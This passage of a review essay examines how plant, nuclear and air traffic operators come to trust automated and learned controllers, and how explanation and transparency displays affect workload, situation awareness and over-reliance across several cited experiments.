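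Neither company reports having measured that understanding, and there are signs that it was incomplete. In the customer story, a member of the production team recalled that operators phoned him several times during the 35-day run, which came after the six-month review, to ask if they could stop the controller. They were nervous at first because it did things with the valves that they had not thought of. The run continued without a manual takeover.

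One possible reason is that the controller behaved differently once it operated the valves directly. The plant's staff said that it can operate both valves at the same time, which a human cannot, so operators who had entered its settings by hand might never have seen it do this. The callers may also have taken little part in the review, or the policy may have changed since. A forecast of the column's level over the next 15 minutes might have answered their question without a phone call, but the companies do not report trying this.

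Even a good six-month trial cannot cover a full year of weather, and serious faults may be too rare to occur during it. The better the controller performs, the less practice operators get at recognising a bad action. One of the plant's staff put the controller's reliability at 100%. The record described by the companies gives little reason to doubt the controller in ordinary conditions, but operators also need to know its limits to calibrate their trust. Four years without a failure would not reveal those limits.

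When operators retire, they take what they learned in a trial with them. ENEOS named the retirement of experienced staff as one of the pressures on its industry. New operators can watch a working controller, and staff say that people pick up new techniques from it. But new operators will not have spent six months deciding whether to accept its advice, so they may need a written explanation more than those who took part in the trial did.

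The case is good evidence that operators can come to accept a learned controller without a detailed account of its reasoning, but weak evidence that the months of watching caused that acceptance. The engineers had already removed behaviour they could not explain, the operators had an off switch, and the controller relieved them of a tiring job. Any of these could have increased their trust. To separate the effect of watching from that of explanation, a plant could give some crews only the recommended settings and others the settings with reasons, and ask both to predict the next valve movement. It could also record which recommendations operators rejected and whether they were right.

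### A simulated formaldehyde plant

An experiment with a simulated formaldehyde plant compared groups that differed in more than the explanation they received. In *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe 92 volunteers, split into four equal groups, who each dealt with three emergencies in a mock control room with three screens and 80 possible alarms.

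| Group | Procedures | Alarms | AI suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | Plain white | No |
| 2 | Paper | Coloured by priority | No |
| 3 | On screen | Coloured by priority | No |
| 4 | On screen | Coloured by priority | Yes |

Most participants were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy, and a few were doctoral students, professors or other staff. Their average age was 25. They were not plant operators, unlike the licensed crews in some nuclear experiments. They watched a five-minute video and had 30 to 45 minutes of training, so they had far less time to get used to the AI support than the operators at Yokkaichi.

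Each emergency lasted 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the flow of nitrogen by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a slow backup while reducing the power of a pump. The hardest began when a temperature control failed, which threatened to overheat the reactor, and many alarms went off at once.

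### What the AI support displayed

The AI support combined a hand-built model with a learned one. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, explain that the hand-built part was an influence diagram, a model of causes, probabilities and possible decisions that experts had based on the plant's physics. It estimates how likely each possible fault is and chooses the action with the highest expected utility:

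EU(*a*) = Σⱼ *U*(*a*, *h*ⱼ) × *P*(*h*ⱼ | evidence)

Here *a* is an action, *h*ⱼ a possible fault, and *U* the score for taking action *a* if the fault is *h*ⱼ. In an invented example, the readings make a failed pressure controller 80% likely and a failed nitrogen supply 20% likely. Adjusting the nitrogen by hand scores 10 if the controller has failed and 0 if the supply has failed. Switching to the backup scores 4 if the controller has failed and 10 if the supply has failed. The expected utilities are 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 for adjusting by hand and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 for the backup, so the system would recommend adjusting by hand.

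When a step needed an exact setting, a policy trained by reinforcement learning supplied it. Separate policies handled different faults, each with a reward that fell as the plant moved away from its setpoints. The influence diagram could give only a range for the setting, which was used to check the policy's number. If the number fell outside the range, the participant saw the range instead. Only someone who knew this rule could easily infer from seeing a range that the two models disagreed.

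A suggestion box showed the cause of the predicted failure, sometimes before any alarm had sounded, along with a shortened procedure and the recommended setting. An acknowledgement button blinked whenever the suggestion changed. In Chen and colleagues' transparency model, the box contained a proposed action, some reasoning and a limited forecast. A participant might read why the nitrogen flow needed adjusting, but the description of the box includes no reason for the exact value recommended.

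### Effects on workload, awareness and performance

Abbas and colleagues compared the AI group with the group that had only on-screen procedures. They report 47 participants, but their group sizes, 23 and 25, add up to 48.

| Measure | AI group, compared with on-screen procedures only |
|---|---|
| Time to react and to recover the plant | Shorter |
| Accuracy of control actions | Higher |
| Alarms, and plant screens opened | Fewer |
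| Reported workload | Lower |
| Situation awareness scores | Lower |
| Consequences for the plant | Nearly the same |

These results are averages that the researchers rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so they show the direction of each difference but not its size in seconds or degrees. The reported significance tests concern correlations between measures, so it is hard to tell which group differences could be due to chance.

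The gain in accuracy is also less impressive than it looks, because accuracy meant how closely a participant's action matched the one in the operating manual, and only the AI group had a calculated setting to copy. The AI group was faster but did not clearly do better on the consequences measure, which recorded whether the plant shut down, the reactor overheated, air contaminated the tank or everything stayed safe.

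When many alarms arrived together, the AI group became less accurate and reported a higher workload. The policy's recommended cooling temperature for the reactor kept rising and falling, so participants had to keep changing the setting while dealing with the alarms. Abbas and colleagues suggest either full automation or manual handling in such situations. More explanation would probably not have helped much, since participants already had more to do than they could manage. The same problem limits supervised trials, because an operator who can enter a setting every 15 minutes for six months can't keep up with a controller that needs a new one every few seconds.

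Amazu and colleagues asked participants to rate how helpful the procedures were on a scale from 1 to 5. Ratings did not differ significantly between the AI group and the group with on-screen procedures only in any of the three emergencies. In the hardest emergency, the average was 3.10 in the AI group and 3.32 in the other group.

Colouring alarms by priority had a clearer effect. In the easiest emergency, participants with paper procedures rated the help they got in distinguishing priorities at 2.81 with plain alarms and 4.38 with coloured ones. The low rating is to be expected, because the group with plain alarms had no such help. But Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, also observed that this group took longer to react, and that some of its members followed the wrong procedure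 because they could not tell which alarm was critical. The three colours apparently helped people decide where to look, even though they gave no information about causes.

The researchers observed that many participants in the AI group preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI suggestions, and some turned to the suggestions only when they realised they had too little time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, became confused and thought that the two conflicted. Some then stopped using the AI support. The short suggestions were meant to save effort, but participants who wanted to check them against the full procedures had more to read than with the procedures alone.

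Participants' reported trust in the AI also did not always match how much they relied on it. Abbas and colleagues compared a participant who mostly used the on-screen procedures and failed with another who followed the AI's suggestions and recovered faster. The one who failed reported more trust in the AI. The researchers think this person believed, in hindsight, that following the advice would have gone better. However, a comparison of two people is weak evidence.

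### Why the groups cannot isolate explanation level

Compared with on-screen procedures, AI support added an early warning, a diagnosis, a shorter list of steps, an exact setting and a blinking button. Any of these could have made participants faster. No group received the diagnosis or the exact setting without the other, so the results cannot show whether knowing the cause mattered.

The other comparisons don't test explanation level either. The paper and on-screen procedures had much the same wording, so comparing them tests the medium. Comparing plain and coloured alarms tests how easily people can find the urgent one. The AI group also kept the full on-screen procedures, so its results mix people who followed the AI's suggestions with people who ignored them.

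The abstract of Abbas and colleagues' paper mentions increased situation awareness, but the results section reports lower scores in the AI group. Part of the reason may be that the groups answered different questions. Researchers asked the AI group what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear what to do and why. They asked the other participants which alarm needed checking first and why it had gone off. A person can understand a suggestion well and the state of the plant poorly, or the reverse. The timing also differed. According to *Experiment data* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024), the AI group answered right after specific actions, while the other groups answered at set points, mainly in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes.

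The awareness questionnaire raises another doubt. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* gives the usual score, *U* − (*D* − *S*), where *U* is how well the person understands the situation, *D* the demands it makes on attention and *S* the attention available. Abbas and colleagues instead print a formula that amounts to *D* − *S*. If they calculated the scores that way, a lower score would be better, because it would mean fewer demands or more attention to spare.

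All participants also faced the emergencies in the same order, from easiest to hardest. By the last one, they had more practice but were probably more tired, so the effects of difficulty, practice and fatigue cannot be separated.

The experiment also could not measure over-reliance. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended settings as optimal, so following them more closely always counted as better performance. They warn that people might depend on the system too much, but testing this would have required giving participants some wrong advice. A clearer experiment would give one group the setting alone and another the setting with its cause, make a few settings deliberately wrong, and count how many of the wrong settings each group accepted.

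## Licensed nuclear operators and visible automation

The people who handled emergencies in the simulated formaldehyde plant were mostly students with less than an hour of training. In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) tested licensed nuclear crews in full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its controls. They ran three experiments on the effects of displays that showed crews more of what the plant's automation was doing. The automation followed fixed rules or written procedures, and none of it was learned.

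### Making small automatic devices visible

A nuclear plant contains many automatic devices that act on one component or a small group of them. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five kinds, all of which the first two experiments covered:

- Interlocks block actions in situations where they would be unsafe.
- Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature, pressure and power.
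- Limitations keep readings within set operating values.
- Protections keep readings within set safety-critical values.
- Programs switch groups of components on or off in a fixed sequence.

A conventional display may show that a pump has stopped but not that an interlock stopped it. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes how the experimenters filled such gaps. They marked automatic activity next to the components on the displays, added separate displays for following controllers and programs in detail, and used spoken and visual messages to report what the automation was doing. The crews operated the plant themselves and responded to faults.

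With this information, crews reacted faster to both minor and major upsets. They detected more deviations and achieved more of their goals, such as completing every step of a start-up sequence. They also rated the work as less complex, although they had more to look at. Chen and colleagues had expected transparency to increase workload. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest one explanation, that operators who can see what the automation is doing no longer have to infer it from several pieces of information held in mind.

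The spoken messages came closest to testing how much detail an explanation needs. In the first experiment, they told crews which equipment had failed but not why, and the crews rated their situation awareness no higher than with the conventional displays. In the second, ratings improved when the messages also gave the reason. Van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that the self-rating questionnaire measures people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. Another experiment in their review used this questionnaire and a more objective test, and only the test showed a benefit from transparency. The Halden crews' faster reactions and better detection don't depend on self-ratings, but those gains came from the displays and messages together, so they don't show how much the reasons contributed.

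### An agent that started up the plant

In the third experiment, a software agent took over much of the crew's job by carrying out the procedures for a cold start-up. The crew monitored the agent and intervened when something interrupted it. In one condition, operators had to work out what was happening from the plant's readings alone. In the other, they also had two displays showing the current part of the sequence, any alerts, the actions still to come and what the agent had already done.

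A talk by Jamieson, printed in *Visualisering og grensesnitt* (Johnsen, 2011), describes what appears to be the same agent. The agent's goal was to bring the reactor to 50% power. If a problem arose, such as a seal steam fault, the agent paused and held the plant in its current state until the operator had dealt with the problem and pressed "Continue".

The additional displays did not improve goal achievement, self-rated performance, situation awareness or workload. Crews detected fewer process deviations and verified system information less often when they had the displays. Yet Jamieson reported that the displays increased trust in the automation and that operators liked the design, which gave them a good overview and helped them predict what would happen.

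More trust, less checking and poorer detection together suggest over-reliance but do not prove it, because a crew can miss a deviation while the agent is working correctly. The agent itself may also have contributed. Jamieson's talk reports similar overall performance with and without the agent, but worse detection with it.

### Why the agent displays did not help

Skraaning and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment at the Halden laboratory in Norway, apparently this one, as evidence that visible automation can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. Workload ratings were no higher with the displays than without them, so the results fit distraction better than overload. An operator who spends time following the agent's progress has less time to watch the plant, but may not feel any busier.

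Crews may also have lost track of the plant because they were no longer controlling it, a problem known as being "out of the loop". Jamieson and Skraaning looked for this in the 2009 data, using awareness scores, task performance, video, interviews and the judgements of an expert who watched the crews. They identified 17 probable cases and had specialists analyse them, but concluded that the expected loss of performance was absent. This is evidence against the idea, although a search for distinct episodes could miss a slight, general fall in vigilance.

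The data cannot separate the other likely reasons, because several things changed at once between the earlier experiments and the third:

| | First two experiments | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| What the automation did | Small tasks on individual components | The start-up of the whole plant |
| What the crew did | Operated the plant | Monitored the agent and intervened |
| Where the information was | Partly next to the components | On dedicated displays |
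| What it covered | Activity and, in the second experiment, reasons for failures | Past, current and planned actions, and alerts |

The missing reasons may have mattered most when the agent paused and operators had to take over. Operators complained that its strategy was unclear at those moments. They were also unfamiliar with automation that controlled a whole plant, whereas the operators at Yokkaichi had six months to get used to a controller for two valves. The 2009 experiment varied staffing, overview displays and scenario complexity as well as transparency. This variation could hide a modest benefit, but it would not by itself explain why detection got worse.

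Skraaning and Jamieson conclude that transparency has real benefits for component-level automation, but that designers should be cautious about assuming the same for agents. How this applies to a learned controller may depend on the scope of its task. The Yokkaichi controller is closer in scope to the devices in the first two experiments than to the start-up agent. But a neural-network policy has no triggering rule that a designer could display, as they can for an interlock.

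### Automation that goes unnoticed

Designers sometimes choose to hide automation from operators entirely. Skraaning and colleagues treat the MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX as a failure of this "seeing-through" approach.

Boeing had mounted larger engines further forward and higher on the wing than on earlier 737s, which made it more likely that pilots would climb too steeply and risk a stall. Boeing added MCAS to make the new model handle like the old ones, since retraining pilots is expensive. It at first considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed, but later came to consider MCAS part of the speed trim system and combined the light with that system's failure indicator. Boeing also asked to leave MCAS out of the flight manual and the training material, and the US aviation regulator agreed. Meeting minutes record the worry that presenting MCAS as a new function could have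 "a greater certification and training impact".

The warning light might not have been enough, because it would have signalled a failure of MCAS rather than each activation. In both accidents, the software responded to a false sensor reading much as Boeing had programmed it to. The pilots needed to know that MCAS was pushing the nose down and that it was relying on a faulty sensor, which correspond to the current action and the reason for it in the three-level model.

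Skraaning and colleagues do not reject unnoticed automation in general. They speculate that MCAS might have been safe if it had required several sensors to agree, if the sensors had been less prone to maintenance faults, and if the cockpit had not overloaded pilots and obscured problems. They argue that designers should decide whether automation goes unnoticed based on evidence from realistic tests with people, not to save money on training or avoid regulatory scrutiny. They also point out that a neural network's opacity is usually a by-product of its complexity, whereas Boeing chose to hide MCAS. An operator facing an unexplained action may not notice this difference.

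### Evidence on the three-level model

Skraaning and colleagues assessed experiments that tested the three-level model of actions, reasons and forecasts. All the experiments came from military settings or robot control.

| Outcome | Results as more levels were added |
|---|---|
| Task performance | Sometimes improved as predicted, but sometimes did not follow the predicted trend |
| Workload | Weak, non-significant effects in most tests; large effects on only some dimensions in one |
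| Trust | Convincing support in one study; effects limited to parts of the data in another |
| Situation awareness | Small gains in one study, none in another; three reported no results |

Researchers also put similar content at different transparency levels, sometimes within a single design, and displays from the laboratory that developed the model were inconsistent with one another. If a "level 2" display fails to help, the model may be wrong or the display may not have followed it. Skraaning and colleagues also wanted a baseline condition with no added transparency, so that experimenters could compare each level against it.

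The clearest support for transparency in van de Merwe and colleagues' review comes from studies in which people judged an agent's proposals. In one experiment, greater transparency led participants to accept more correct proposals and reject more incorrect ones. A similar study also found more correct responses. This is a stronger result than in the first section's invented example, where the operator caught more errors but also rejected more good actions.

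But every experiment in the review raised transparency by adding information, so deeper explanations also contained more information. Even consistent gains from the third level would therefore not show that operators needed the forecast in particular.

### What reviews and later experiments found

The review covers 17 experiments published from 2000 to early 2021. Van de Merwe and colleagues found promising effects on situation awareness and performance, without added workload, when people responded to proposals or supervised an agent, but less encouraging results when people only monitored the automation. Transparency increased workload in two experiments. In one, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical effort, which the experimenters thought might reflect the extra reading.

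Most of this evidence has little relevance to control rooms. Nine of the experiments were military, and 12 used students or other people without professional expertise in the task. The Halden study was the only one set in a nuclear plant.

A later meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues was more positive. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, it found that transparency had a large effect on accuracy and a medium effect on speed, and increased situation awareness. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation, which helps only when the automation is right.

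Some experiments differ from this average. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* notes that transparency typically helps people use advice more accurately, but that some studies found no benefit and at least one found less accurate use, because participants became biased towards agreeing with the advice. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), greater transparency did not make decisions more accurate, but participants checked the automation less and no longer took extra time over high-risk decisions.

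The paper counts less checking and faster decisions as benefits, which is reasonable if the checking was unnecessary, but the same change could be dangerous in a control room. It also reports that people checked more on high-risk missions and rejected more wrong advice, and it suggests that the extra effort was not necessarily a problem.

Other experiments are relevant to how designers should present the information. *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025) found that additional information improved performance only when a recommendation came with it. *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, by Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, found that people who chose their own level of transparency were no more accurate than people with a fixed level. The second result matters for displays that show most of their detail only after a click, because designers often assume that operators will open what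 they need.

### Learned diagnosis aids

Much recent work on learned systems for nuclear operators concerns diagnosis. When alarms go off, the crew has to identify the fault and decide whether to start one of many abnormal operating procedures, each written for one kind of disturbance. The crew can use a learned model to help identify the likely fault, but the model does not control the plant.

Such a model can behave unpredictably when a fault differs from those in its training data, and a broken instrument can mislead it. It may also become less accurate when it moves from simulated data to a real plant. For these reasons, Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, argue that an operator should be able to examine a diagnosis before acting on it. They propose a single screen that takes operators through four kinds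 of information:

1. The result is the name of the most likely abnormal state and the number of its procedure, in a yellow panel.
2. The time margin is the time left before the plant trips (shuts down automatically), with a colour for the level of risk.
3. The reasons appear on a diagram of the plant, where red, orange and yellow mark systems that made a high, medium or low contribution to the diagnosis.
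4. The verification panel shows whether the plant meets each entry condition for the procedure, and warns of a faulty signal if there is one.

Selecting an item opens the readings behind it and their trends. The paper's abstract gives a different order, with the reasons second, the entry conditions third and the time margin last. Putting time second makes sense for a crew under pressure, because the time left determines how much of the rest they can read.

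The entry conditions are especially useful because operators can check them against the plant's readings without understanding the model. Suppose the model diagnoses a leak, but the procedure for that leak requires a falling tank level and the level is steady. The table would mark the condition as false, giving the operator a specific reason to doubt the diagnosis or wait. The coloured diagram, which resembles an engineer's attribution chart reduced to three colours, is harder to check and may look just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong.

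Cho and Lee want operators to compare several possible diagnoses instead of a single confirmed one, but the main panel shows only the top result. The alternatives and the model's confidence in each diagnosis appear only when the operator selects that result, so an operator in a hurry could act on a 51% diagnosis as readily as on a 99% one.

In *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model*, Shin and Lee try to make a doubtful diagnosis easier to spot. Their software calculates how relevant each reading was to the diagnosis, and a second model uses that pattern to estimate how trustworthy the diagnosis is. The operator would not have to interpret the pattern, but an unfamiliar fault could cause both models to err at once.

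Cho and Lee have not yet tested their display with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. Those measures would show whether the display as a whole helps, but they would show whether it reduces over-reliance only if some of the system's diagnoses were wrong.

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Technology for Predictive Maintenance* (Walker, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) reports user feedback on a related tool, though not from control-room crews. Working with the operator of a nuclear plant, the researchers built a display that explains a learned model's diagnoses of faults in cooling-water equipment, such as fouling. The display offers several levels of information and can adjust them to the user's role. Responses to a survey at a nuclear instrumentation conference suggested that people would be comfortable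 acting on a recommendation without understanding the algorithm, as long as the display gave them enough information to trust it. The survey measured opinions, not decisions, so it cannot show whether that trust would be justified.

### What nuclear stakeholders want explained

Before building a display, designers can also ask people what they want to know. Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) did this in an interview study, *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* According to Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, the researchers presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios, asked what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things to one another.

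Scenarios give people something more concrete to respond to than a general question about explainability, but the information people ask for may not improve their work. The Halden operators liked the agent displays but detected fewer deviations when they had them.

Luckcuck and colleagues use a hypothetical robot to show how questions differ between audiences. The robot patrols a nuclear waste store, measures radiation at a series of waypoints and keeps a set distance from the waste drums. Its operator might ask why it went to waypoint C instead of B, and learn that it had detected an obstacle on the way to B. A nuclear inspector might instead check whether the robot would obey its safety rules in a situation that has not arisen, by asking why it cannot go to a waypoint beside a drum. To answer, the software would try to plan the trip without moving the robot, then report which safety rule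 prevented it.

In this design, the robot's main decisions follow explicit plans, and learning handles narrower tasks such as recognising objects in images. That makes the decisions easier to explain, but an explanation can accurately describe a decision that was based on a mistaken perception. If the robot mistook a shadow for an obstacle, for example, it would report an obstacle. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest including an image of the supposed obstacle so that the operator can check. They also recommend less detail in an emergency, when reading a long explanation could use up time needed to prevent an accident.

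## Air traffic controllers and learned conflict advice

A controller can safely separate two aircraft on a collision course in many ways, whereas a diagnosis of a plant fault is either right or wrong. Either aircraft can turn left or right, early or late, or move to another altitude. They have to stay at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically, and any margin beyond that is partly a matter of preference. Controllers can therefore compare software's advice with a solution of their own, but most have never done so at work. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that current tools warn of conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do.

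The European research project MAHALO tested how controllers respond to advice depending on whether it matches their own methods and how much explanation comes with it. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control* sorts systems into a grid by what they do and whether the controller can see why. A system that does something strange is "stupid" if the controller cannot see why and "peculiar" if the controller can. A system that does "the right thing" is "confusing" if the controller cannot see why and "perfect" if the controller can. In this grid, the right thing means what the controller would have done, so a system that copied a controller's bad habits would also count as doing the right thing.

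In an earlier project, 16 controllers unknowingly received disguised replays of their own past solutions as advice. They accepted the replays more often than other advice and responded to them faster. The MAHALO team expected explanations to be most useful when the advice differed from what the controller would have done.

### Where the advice came from

*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, a 2022 paper by Westin, Borst and colleagues, reports the main experiment. Thirty-four controllers in Italy and Sweden took part, but the researchers excluded two because of faulty data. The remaining 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden averaged about 21 and 17 years of experience, respectively. Each controller first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand, with six traffic situations presented six times each. The team then prepared three kinds of advice.

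Group advice came from supervised learning, in which a model trains on examples that include the answer. Each example paired a small image of a diagram showing which headings were safe with a controller's solution. Each solution had one of 16 labels for the size and direction of the turn, and a neural network learned to predict the label from the image. For example, a 15° right turn by aircraft A was labelled "aircraft A, 11–15 degrees". The network trained on 720 solutions for the Italian trial and on 1,296 solutions from both countries for the Swedish trial.

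The researchers planned to train a separate network for each controller to produce personal advice, but 36 solutions per person were too few to do this reliably. They instead looked for consistent patterns in each controller's repeated solutions and based the advice on those. Linköping University, where Westin works, describes this as conventional data analysis, so the personal advice did not come from a learned model. The advice only roughly matched each controller's own solutions, because most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

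Optimised advice came from a system that combined reinforcement learning with a fixed formula and did not take the controllers' preferences into account. The formula treated aircraft like electrical charges that repel each other, and the destination like an opposite charge that attracts them. Reinforcement learning was used to choose a few settings, mainly how much separation to aim for and how far ahead to act, which the formula turned into a heading. The learned part used Q-learning, a method that estimates how much total reward each available option will earn in a given situation. Training favoured choices that kept aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

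The target separation matters because it largely determines the turn. If two aircraft fly at the same speed on a collision course and are *D* nautical miles apart, turning one of them by an angle θ makes them miss each other by about

miss distance = *D* × sin(θ/2)

if the time taken to turn is ignored. At a distance of 60 nautical miles, a target of 6.6 requires a turn of about 13° and a target of 10.5 requires about 20°. If the controller waits until the aircraft are 40 miles apart, the larger target requires about 30°.

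### Three levels of explanation

| Explanation level | What the controller saw |
|---|---|
| Low | A line showing the advised heading |
| Medium | The line, plus a diagram with rings for speed and red zones for unsafe headings |
| High | The line and diagram, plus text describing the solution and its target separation |

As in the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, each deeper level also contained more information.

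Four to six weeks after the manual trial, the same controllers supervised a software agent that handled routine traffic and proposed one turn per run. They completed 18 runs, one for each combination of two conflicts, the three kinds of advice and three explanation levels. They could carry out the advice as given, adjust the heading by a few degrees, turn the aircraft the other way or change its altitude. Only the Swedish version had a button to reject the advice.

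The simulation then paused while controllers rated how far they agreed with the advice, how well they understood it and how similar it was to their own solution. The researchers also recorded workload, response time and how far the final separation differed from the advised one. They did not report a trust rating, although the closing report, CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, lists trust among the topics the project set out to study.

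### Effects of matching and explanation

Whose preferences the advice followed affected how much controllers agreed with it, but the preferred kind varied.

| Trial | Target separation of optimised advice | Advice with the highest agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, conflict A | 6.6 nautical miles | Optimised |
| Italy, conflict B | 7.7 | No overall difference |
| Sweden, conflict A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised |
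| Sweden, conflict B | 10.5 | Personal and group |

In conflict A, the Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more similar to their own solution than the personal advice, which was derived from their past solutions. They changed the separation in the optimised advice by an average of 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. The optimised advice also differed between the two countries, because the software had different options to choose from. In Italy it came 20 seconds into the run and involved a turn of about 15°. In Sweden it came after more than 90 seconds and had a much larger target separation.

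Explanation level had no significant main effect on any measure. Westin and colleagues had expected more detail to improve controllers' responses, but the trend was in the opposite direction. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Controllers also saw each conflict nine times, so anyone who recognised it in the later runs would have needed little explanation.

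The only significant interaction was for conflict B in Italy. As the explanation became more detailed, controllers agreed more with group advice but less with personal and optimised advice. The drop for personal advice is odd if that advice really matched the controllers' methods, since an explanation should then have confirmed the match.

The interaction may also be due to chance. The team had four continuous measures, two conflicts and two countries, which gives 16 chances to find an interaction. If no real interactions existed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong (*p* = 0.011) would still be about one in six.

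### Why more detail could lower agreement

Westin and colleagues think the detail helped controllers notice that the advice aimed for a different separation than they usually do. A heading line shows where an aircraft will go, but a stated target separation gives controllers a number to compare with their usual margin.

The researchers split the controllers in each country into two equal groups by how close their average separation in the manual trial was to the optimised target. As explanations became more detailed, the closer group responded to the optimised advice the same way or more favourably, while the farther group generally responded less favourably. With the full explanation in Italy's conflict B, the median change to the advised separation was zero in the closer group and 2.57 nautical miles in the farther group. In Sweden's conflict B, the medians were 1.05 and 3.24 nautical miles.

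Conflict A in Italy offers the most direct support. When controllers saw only the heading line, the farther group agreed with the advice more than the closer group. With the full text, the closer group agreed more, but this difference was not statistically significant. The text may have revealed a mismatch that controllers had not noticed from the line alone.

The account is plausible but not well established. There were 84 possible comparisons between the groups, across seven measures, three explanation levels, two conflicts and two countries. Eleven were significant, where chance alone would produce about four. Six of the 11 came from the highest explanation level, and in all six the closer group responded more favourably. But the researchers split participants into groups after noticing a pattern in the manual trial, and the groups barely differed at the boundary. In Italy's conflict B,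 one group's averages were within 1.0 nautical mile of the target and the other's were more than 1.1 away.

### Whether lower acceptance was a failure

The project initially assumed that transparency promotes understanding, acceptance and agreement. CORDIS qualifies this in much the same way as Chen and colleagues, saying that transparency should lower acceptance when the advice is poor. In that case, lower acceptance could mean that the explanation had succeeded.

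The Swedish controllers' changes fit that reading. Both groups reduced the separation in conflict B, and a reduction of 3.24 from 10.5 nautical miles leaves about 7.3, which is still well above the minimum and gives the aircraft a smaller detour. The Italian changes are harder to judge because the paper does not report their direction. A change of 2.57 from 7.7 nautical miles gives either 5.1 or 10.3. At 5.1, a slow response from a pilot or an unexpected wind could bring the aircraft too close together.

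The experiment cannot show whether the text helped controllers catch dangerous advice or only made them more particular about all advice, because none of the advice was objectively wrong. All three kinds of advice were meant to keep the aircraft apart, so accepting them was not over-reliance, and a controller who changed them may have had an equally good solution. The researchers could have tested this by including a few advisories that aimed for a separation of 4 nautical miles.

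The stated target also may not always have been the reason for the advice. The reinforcement-learning system chose a separation and calculated the heading from it, so its stated target was part of the cause. The network behind the group advice predicted a heading, and presumably the researchers worked out the resulting separation afterwards. If so, the same text accompanied the group advice even though the separation it gave was a result of the heading rather than a reason for it.

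Some disagreement was about method rather than separation. According to CORDIS, every advisory turned only one aircraft, whereas some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. Such advice can push controllers towards a method they would not have chosen. It can also add work, because they have to process the advice and compare it with their own plan.

### When controllers want explanations

Interviews with eight licensed controllers suggest that they want reasons mainly when they have time to use them. Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025), in *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, asked them to imagine managing a busy sector in which an AI system proposed turning one aircraft and changing another's altitude. They then asked about explanations in 11 situations, including these:

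| Situation | Controllers who wanted an explanation |
|---|---|
| Writing a report afterwards | 8 of 8 |
| Explaining the decision to a supervisor | 7 |
| Finding out why two similar conflicts received different advice | 6 |
| Disagreeing with the advice | 4 |
| Agreeing with the advice | 1, and only on request |

Controllers tended to rank safety as the most important of these goals and reporting and talking to supervisors as the least important, although the overall differences in ranking were not significant. Demand for explanations was therefore greatest in tasks they considered marginal to controlling traffic.

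The result for disagreement is surprising, because MAHALO's designers expected explanations to be most useful when controllers disagreed with the advice. One controller said they would not need a reason for advice they had already rejected. Another thought an explanation could completely change their decision, particularly if the system had noticed something they had missed. To do that, the explanation would have to arrive before the controller decided.

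For live work, the controllers suggested a "Why?" button that would display a short text or highlight the relevant traffic. One said that "simple keywords are sufficient". For later review, they wanted more detail, including pictures and the surrounding traffic, while they replayed the radar recording. These preferences come from only eight controllers, who were discussing a hypothetical system.

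Another European project, ARTIMATION, built explanations and showed them to air traffic controllers. Fennedy and colleagues report that the controllers preferred advice with no explanation to versions with a heat map or a storyboard. A separate test used charts with red and green bars to show which factors increased or reduced a predicted take-off delay. One chart was made with SHAP, the method Bezold and colleagues used to explain the compressed-air controller. The air traffic controllers preferred one of the other charts but criticised all of them for not showing why the chosen factors mattered operationally.

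### Watching a rule-based and an optimising agent

Project Bluebird in the UK instead discussed with controllers what to display before testing it. The project is a partnership between the air traffic control provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in which controllers watched two software agents direct simulated traffic and commented aloud.

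Neither agent uses a learned policy. Hawk follows a decision tree based on interviews with experts, training materials and instructors' feedback. Falcon searches for efficient flight plans with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies a plan and favours the versions that score better. The sessions therefore show how controllers interpret an agent's behaviour, but not how they would respond to a trained neural network.

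The display circled the aircraft that restricted what a selected aircraft could safely do. It also listed recent clearances (instructions to change heading or altitude) and showed Falcon's planned routes as lines. Hawk never plans beyond the next clearance, so controllers had to infer what it would do next from what it had already done.

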